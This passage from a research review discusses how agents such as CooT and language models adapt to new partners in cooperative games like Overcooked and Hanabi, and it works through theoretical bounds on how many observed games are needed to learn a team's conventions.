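These test partners all had preferences that CooT hadn't seen, but Wang and colleagues built them in much the same way as the training partners. CooT also needed a broad training pool. In Coordination Ring, its average return fell from 38.3 with 36 training partners to 29.1 with 12. An agent may therefore need just a few games with a new partner, but only after training on thousands of games with other partners.

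### How quickly CooT adapted

Averaged over the five kitchens, CooT improved during the first 15 games and then levelled off, though the pace varied between kitchens. In a separate ten-game test in Coordination Ring, it averaged 29.6 points in the first game and 39.6 over the first five. That implies an average of about 42 in games two to five, so one or two games may have been enough for most of the gain. In Counter Circuit, it did not improve, averaging 21.3 in the first game and 21.1 over the first five. With several recipes, it kept improving through all 50 games.

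CooT remembers only five games, so it can't have improved after the fifth by storing more of them. The stored games may instead have become more useful. As CooT plays better, they look more like the games in its training data, where the partner already has a suitable teammate, and this may help CooT improve further.

Wang and colleagues also changed CooT's partner without warning. The three partners preferred to keep moving, to stand still or to avoid dishes. After a change, CooT needed one to six games, 3.7 on average, to reach the return it would have had with the new partner all along. This is consistent with its limited memory, which no longer holds any games with the old partner after five games with the new one.

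Remembering more games helped only up to a point. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 33.9 points with one game in memory, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older games were misleading because CooT and its partner no longer played together in the same way. This may be right, but the evidence is thin, because the drop from five games to seven is about 5 points and CooT's averages in this kitchen typically varied by 4 to 5 points between training runs. Another possible cause is that seven games of 200 steps are a longer input for a small network to process.

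The order of events within the records also mattered. Shuffling all the steps during training lowered the average return from 37.5 to 29.4, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not lower it. CooT seems to learn from short sequences, such as a partner picking up an onion and then putting it in a pot. In Hanabi, a similar agent would need to see each hint together with the play that followed it.

### Playing with people

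Wang and colleagues also tested CooT with 36 people in Coordination Ring. Each person played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, in random order. People couldn't see the agents' names and could tell the agents apart only by colour.

| Agent | Average return | Rating as a collaborator | Rating for adapting | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
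| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Clone | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT led with people in this kitchen, although it had done no better than MEP or HSP with trained partners. People also adapt to the agent, which could make small improvements by CooT more valuable. The lead is uncertain because CooT's average has a reported spread of 9.5 points.

The evidence that people noticed CooT adapting is weaker. They rated it only slightly above MEP for adaptation. Nine people mentioned adaptation in their comments on CooT, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. Some said it learned to wait for their onions or got out of their way. But 13 people made negative comments about CooT, compared with 11 for MEP, and several complained that it kept blocking their path.

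Scores and ratings are both useful because they don't always match. Fukushima and colleagues cite a Hanabi study in which people preferred rule-based partners to trained ones even though the scores were similar.

### Could CooT start with observed games?

CooT trains on records of partners playing with teammates who already suit them, but it begins each test with no records. It then fills its memory with its own early games, in which it may still be hindering its partner. Five games between the partner and a good teammate would be more like its training data. If CooT had these games before it started, it might play as well in its first game as it now does after several.

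Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They started with empty slots to measure how well CooT adapts through its own play. In their conclusion, they suggest that filling the slots with games from similar partners could improve CooT's play in the early games. Games from the actual partner should be at least as useful.

However, watching a partner play with its own team may not show an agent how to play with that partner. If two copies of a cook that avoids dishes play together, both will avoid fetching plates. Their games would reveal the preference but not how a good teammate should respond to it. In CooT's training data, the other player always demonstrates a suitable response. An agent that watched two copies would have to work out that response itself or draw on what it had learned with similar partners.

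Using observed games might also prevent the decline after five games, if outdated records cause it. An established team's members don't change how they play while a newcomer learns, so their first recorded game is as relevant as their tenth. Ten two-player games of Hanabi contain about 650 actions, and CooT's memory already holds 1,000 steps, so the length of the records shouldn't be a serious obstacle in that game.

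It is less clear whether CooT could learn Hanabi's conventions. In a kitchen, a partner's preferences show in what it picks up and where it goes, but a hint has no such visible connection to its meaning. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover explicit communication. A Hanabi version would also need a large pool of teams with different conventions, and a good response to each.

### Giving a language model its partner's records

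As of December 2026, no published test appears to have had a language model read records of its partner's games before playing. Hayler and colleagues suggest studying coordination from a few demonstrations in future work. The examples in their prompts were not records of the partner.

Dizdarević and colleagues kept their language model's Hanabi prompt short, partly because models can overlook information in the middle of a long one. Adding ten complete games would make the prompt much longer, so a model might miss the one hint that reveals a convention, though newer models may do better.

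Fukushima and colleagues came closer to testing adaptation. They paired language models with a version of Full, a program that interprets the hints it receives as instructions to play or discard. Five model configurations each played 50 games with it. The models kept a written list of conventions from one game to the next, which started with advice to assume the partner is rational and cooperative.

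The models made little use of Full's hints. Of the cards that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with written reasoning played, 96% to 97% were already certain to fit. A model that waits for that certainty gains nothing from a hint's conventional meaning. GPT-5.4 played only 158 cards and discarded 755, while Full played 391.

GPT-5.4-mini without written reasoning took more risks. It played 56 uncertain cards, and 77% of these plays failed, compared with the 72% predicted from literal information alone. It doesn't seem to have learned anything extra from Full's choice of hints. Full did benefit from the models' hints. Its own plays failed 12 to 38 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, perhaps simply because the models hinted at playable cards.

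These results leave open whether language models can learn a partner's conventions. Most games stopped after 30 rounds, and each configuration had only one run with Full. The analysis combined all 50 games, so it can't show whether a model improved over time. The models also learned from their own cautious games, in which they rarely tried out what a hint might mean, and they never saw Full play with a partner that understood it.

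Experiments with ordinary language are more encouraging. In a reference game, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from several. When people repeat the game, they develop shorter descriptions that both understand. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that language models form conventions as people do, but that a model and a person don't form them when playing together.

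Training can improve this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model trained in simulated games to communicate successfully in fewer words. When it played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter during a game, while success rose by 16%. With abstract shapes, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The two players in these games build a convention together, though, whereas a newcomer to a Hanabi team has to learn an existing one.

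A test of a language model as a newcomer would need two control prompts, one with no games and one with ten games by an equally strong team that has different conventions. If the other team's games raised the score as much as the partner's games did, the model would have learned to play Hanabi better in general. Only a higher score with the partner's games than with the other team's would show that it had learned something about the partner's team.

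## How many observed games are enough in theory?

The number of games an agent has to observe depends on how many conventions the team might have and how often the situations that tell them apart come up in those games. In a small game, we can calculate this number exactly. When players react to everything that has happened so far, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Some habits never show up, however many games the agent observes.

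### A language with 6,840 versions

In the language experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks is the goal by sending one of 20 symbols. If the speaker uses a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 6,840, or about 12.7 bits.

The first recorded message, shown with its goal, reduces the 6,840 possible codes to 342. A message about a second goal leaves 18, and a message about the third leaves one. Another message about a goal the newcomer has already seen rules out no more codes.

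A newcomer who will be the speaker has to see the symbols for all three goals. If the goals are equally likely, this takes 5.5 messages on average: one for the first goal, 1.5 for the second and three for the third. A new listener needs only 2.5 messages on average, because once it knows two symbols, any other symbol must refer to the remaining goal. A speaker can't work out the last symbol this way, since 18 are still possible. For a 95% chance of having seen enough, the speaker needs 11 messages and the listener needs four.

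These figures apply when the speaker never makes a mistake and uses exactly one symbol per goal, and the newcomer knows how to play the rest of the game.

### Noise, rare situations and memory

Suppose the speaker sends a random wrong symbol 20% of the time. After one message about a goal, the newcomer can be 80% sure of its symbol. A second message with the same symbol raises this to 99.7%. Seeing every goal twice takes 9.6 messages on average, and the newcomer needs more if messages about the same goal disagree.

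Rare situations can matter more than noise. If two goals each come up 49% of the time and the third only 2%, a new speaker needs about 50 messages on average. A new listener needs only 2.9, because it can work out the rare symbol by elimination. A speaker that doesn't wait for the third symbol would fail in at most 2% of rounds, so waiting may not be worthwhile here, but a rare misunderstanding in Hanabi can do far more damage.

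Memory has the largest effect on how many games are needed. Suppose each recorded episode has two rounds, and the speaker's code in the second round depends on the goal in the first. The second round then has nine possible situations, and seeing a new speaker in all of them takes 25.5 episodes on average. A third round whose code depends on both earlier goals has 27 possible situations, which raises the average to 105 episodes.

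### General guarantees for copying

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee for copying a player from recorded games. It applies when the player always does the same thing in the same situation and follows one of a known list of policies. The learner chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected score then falls short of the player's by at most:

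8R × ln(2 × number of policies / δ) / n

R is the highest possible score and n is the number of recorded games. For the 6,840 codes, with R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the loss is about 100/n. It therefore takes about 1,000 games to guarantee a loss below 0.1, although 11 messages are usually enough in the language game. With ten games, the guarantee is useless because it allows a loss of 10 in a game worth 1 point. The limit is this high because it has to hold for every game and every list of policies.

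The limit grows only logarithmically with the number of codes, so squaring that number, to nearly 47 million, raises the limit only from 100/n to 171/n. If the player sometimes chooses at random, though, the guaranteed loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many games.

A list of policies can also be so long that its logarithm is large. If a player can choose either of two actions in each of 64 situations, there are 2<sup>64</sup> policies, and every extra situation doubles the number. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the unavoidable loss in the worst case is proportional to:

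number of situations × (length of game)² / n

The game's length is squared because a copier's errors build up as the game goes on. If a player reacts to the whole history, every history counts as a separate situation. Two players with two actions each can produce 64 histories in three steps and more than a million in ten.

### A population with a private handshake

A newcomer might need fewer records if it could assume its partners were sensible. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, tested this idea in games where two players repeatedly choose actions at the same time, for a fixed number of steps. Each player has a private type, which determines its payoffs. The newcomer has records of members of a population playing together, including both players' types, but it doesn't know its partner's type when it plays.

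Loftin and colleagues make two assumptions about the population:

- Members are consistent. Whatever the partner does, a member's average payoff is almost as high as the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.
- Members are compatible. When two of them play together, each earns nearly as much as it would at some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

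Both assumptions are needed. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Two consistent players can settle on B, since neither gains by switching alone. If the whole population does this, its records contain no examples of the better outcome. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025), by the same researchers, explains why compatibility isn't enough on its own either. Compatible members may respond to a single wrong move by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game, so an outsider would have to copy them perfectly.

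Even with both assumptions, a newcomer without data can't be sure of cooperating. The members might begin with a handshake, a sequence of k actions that reveals their types. If the handshake succeeds, they play an equilibrium that suits both types. If it fails, a member switches to a learning rule that protects its own payoff but may never reveal its type. A different handshake would have worked equally well, so the newcomer can't deduce which one the members use.

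With N actions per player, there are N<sup>2k</sup> possible joint openings. Suppose they are all equally likely and the newcomer has seen M of them. The next partner requires an unseen one with probability 1 − M/N<sup>2k</sup>. The newcomer then has to guess its own k actions, and it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/N<sup>k</sup>. Its chance of failure is the product:

P(failure) = (1 − 1/N<sup>k</sup>) × (1 − M/N<sup>2k</sup>)

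For two actions and three steps, a newcomer that has seen 32 of the 64 openings fails with probability 7/8 × 1/2, or about 0.44. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, it needs:

M ≥ N<sup>2k</sup> × [1 − δN<sup>k</sup> / (N<sup>k</sup> − 1)]

With δ = 0.1, this comes to 57 of the 64 openings. The formula in Theorem 3.4 appears to contain an error, because it divides by N − 1 where the derivation gives N<sup>k</sup> − 1. In this example, the printed version would require 397 different openings, but only 64 exist. The proof also ends with a growth rate of N<sup>3k</sup>, but the theorem has the correct rate, N<sup>2k</sup>.

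M is the number of different openings, but records often repeat an opening the newcomer has already seen. The table shows how many games it takes, on average, to see enough different openings when each player has two actions.

| Handshake steps | Possible openings | Openings needed for failure below 10% | Average games to see that many | Chance of failure after ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3% |
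| 2 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 39% |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 138 | 75% |
| 4 | 256 | 229 | 572 | 90% |

This is close to a worst case, because the newcomer learns nothing about other openings from seeing one. A more orderly handshake would be much easier to learn. Suppose there are eight equally common types, and each always opens with its own sequence of three actions. Ten games show 20 players, so the chance that none of them has the newcomer's type is (7/8)<sup>20</sup>, or about 7%. The partner's sequence is equally likely to be missing from the records.

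### Copy first, then commit

Once the handshake is over, the newcomer may no longer need to copy the population. Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy called imitate-then-commit:

1. The newcomer learns from the records how members play the first c steps.
2. It copies them for those c steps and notes which pairs of actions occur.
3. It uses these pairs to choose a strategy that doesn't depend on the partner's later moves.
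4. It keeps to that strategy for the rest of the game.

Suppose the players both chose A in 60% of the copied steps and both chose B in the other 40%. The newcomer then commits to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. A partner that learns from experience should soon choose the matching action. If it always plays its best response, it expects to earn at least as much as it did while the newcomer was copying.

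To measure success, Loftin and colleagues use altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would earn at its least favourable efficient equilibrium. Let T be the length of the game and K the number of recorded games. Their upper bound on the average regret per step is:

2δ + copying error + [1 + 2(T − c)/T] × ε

copying error = N<sup>2(c+1)</sup> × number of types × c² × ln K / K

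Here ε is how far members may fall short of perfect consistency and compatibility, and δ is the probability that they fall short by more than ε. More records reduce only the copying error.

The strategy needs less data because the exponent contains c, the number of copied steps, instead of the T that full imitation would have. In a 20-step game with two actions, copying only the first ten steps makes the factor in front of (ln K)/K about four million times smaller.

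Even so, the bound requires far more data than a real newcomer is likely to have. With eight types and a copying phase of just three steps, the formula as printed requires about 2.7 million games to bring the copying error down to 0.1. The handshake calculation gave an average of 138 games for three steps. The larger number is sufficient for a guarantee, but fewer games may be enough in practice.

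The copying phase also has to last longer than the handshake, because the proof assumes that members come close to an efficient average payoff within the first c steps. If a three-step handshake earns nothing and every later step earns 1 point, the average doesn't reach 0.9 until step 30. The formula would then contain 2<sup>62</sup> in place of 2<sup>8</sup>. A newcomer could probably learn from much less data if members repeat one pair of actions after the handshake, but the bound doesn't account for this.

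The second half of the strategy relies on the partner's rationality. A consistent partner has to respond to a committed newcomer, because ignoring it would reduce the partner's payoff too much. A partner that follows a fixed policy, as most test partners in Hanabi do, does not adapt in this way, so the newcomer has to fit in with its conventions throughout the game.

Consistency may also be too weak an assumption for the proof. Suppose two players spend the first half of a game alternating between A and B, always matching and earning 1 point per step. The newcomer then commits to A. Always choosing A would have earned the partner 75% of the possible points over the whole game. The partner already has 50%, so it could miss half of the remaining points and still be perfectly consistent. The proof appears not to cover this case. The extra loss averages at most c/T per step, so it matters little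 when the copying phase is a small part of the game.

### When the partner keeps adapting

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied the case without these assumptions or any observed games. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and they play the same game forever. Her regret is how much more she would have earned on average in the long run by following the best strategy from a given set, such as always choosing the same action. This comparison accounts for how Bob would have reacted to that strategy.

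In the first example, Alice has two actions. One version of Bob gives her 2 points a round as long as she always chooses the first action, and another does the same for the second. After one wrong choice, either version switches permanently to an action that gives her 1 point a round. Alice has to guess on her first move, so she can't guarantee an expected average above 1.5 points a round. If she had watched one game between Bob and a successful partner, she would have known which action to choose.

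Loftin and Oliehoek also considered partners who always forgive, since unforgiving partners like this are perhaps easy to dismiss. If Alice sticks to one action for good, her long-run average payoff with a forgiving partner is the same whatever she did before. But she may have to wait a long time to find out what that average is, and the wait can grow with the number of rounds they have already played. Suppose Bob chooses the best response to Alice's past actions, weighted by how often she took each one. After 100 rounds of her first action, she has to choose the second more than 100 times before he follows.

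The impossibility result uses a game with N actions in which the players earn 1 point for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise. For any learning method Alice might use, there is a forgiving Bob who keeps her regret at or above a value as close as we like to:

½ × [(N − 2)/N]²

With ten actions, this is 0.32 points per round, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. The proof deals with two kinds of learner and then combines them:

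- Some learners eventually settle on one action. Bob acts at random until Alice has very probably settled. From then on, he matches only the action she was least likely to choose.
- Others never stop experimenting. Bob acts at random for long enough that Alice has very probably moved on to another action. He would have matched her if she had stayed.

This Bob is designed around Alice's exact method, so she is unlikely to meet him by accident. If her method mixes the two approaches, it may even be impossible to write a program that plays his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some method could succeed against every forgiving partner whose strategy a computer can run. They suggest limiting the partner to adaptations that make sense given what it believes about Alice. The consistency assumption in the 2024 paper is a related restriction.

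The result doesn't apply to a newcomer with useful records. If Alice had watched someone succeed with this Bob by always choosing the same action, she could always choose that action too and eventually earn just as much.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, found a similar divide in games where actions also change the situation. If the opponent can remember everything the learner has done, the learner's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of games. If the opponent has a limited memory, always reacts in the same way and treats similar strategies similarly, total regret grows only with the square root of that number, so the average regret per game tends to zero.

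### Situations the records never reach

Records of a team that plays well rarely show how it responds to mistakes. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that more games of the same kind sometimes cannot provide this missing information.

Tang and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from records of an earlier version. If every driver follows the recommendations, copying the old app exactly works perfectly. But a driver who turns off the route may reach a road that never appears in the records. The records don't show what the old app would have recommended there, so the new app may give advice that makes turning off worthwhile. Tang and colleagues also constructed a game in which the copy matches the original in every recorded situation, yet one player can gain by deviating. The possible gain grows in proportion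 to the length of the game, even with unlimited records.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem as a ratio of how often a situation arises when one player deviates, divided by how often it appears in the recorded games. If a situation comes up in 20% of games with a deviating player but only 1% of recorded games, the ratio is 20. If it never appears in the recorded games, the ratio is infinite, and the paper proves that in some games no amount of data is then enough.

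*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, a second 2025 paper by Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, proves that in the worst case the number of recorded games has to grow at least in proportion to the largest such ratio. The number also has to grow with 1/(allowed error)², so halving the error takes four times as many games. The learner can avoid the dependence on the ratio if it can ask the original player what that player would do in any situation the learner reaches. The ten-game protocol doesn't allow such questions.

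These two papers mainly study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the danger is an opponent who deliberately leads the learner into unfamiliar situations. A Hanabi partner wouldn't do that, but the newcomer's own mistakes can have the same effect.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a cooperative example in which the records include the situations the players visited but not their actions. Two different joint policies visit each of the three situations equally often, but one earns an average of 2/3 of a point per step and the other loses a point at every step. A newcomer that matched only the recorded situations couldn't tell which policy it had learned.

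Bergerault and colleagues also found conditions under which copying is safe. One is that each recorded player's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. Conventions don't meet this condition, because the best meaning to give a signal depends on how the partner reads it. Another is that a small change in one player's policy never changes the other's best response by much. Conventions can violate this condition too, because the best use of a red hint can change completely if a partner becomes slightly more likely to read it as "card 2" than as "card 4".

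In most of this work on copying, the learner also doesn't know what the players are trying to achieve. A Hanabi newcomer knows the rules and the scoring, so it can often work out a sensible move in a situation the records don't cover. But it can't deduce the team's conventions from the rules and scoring.
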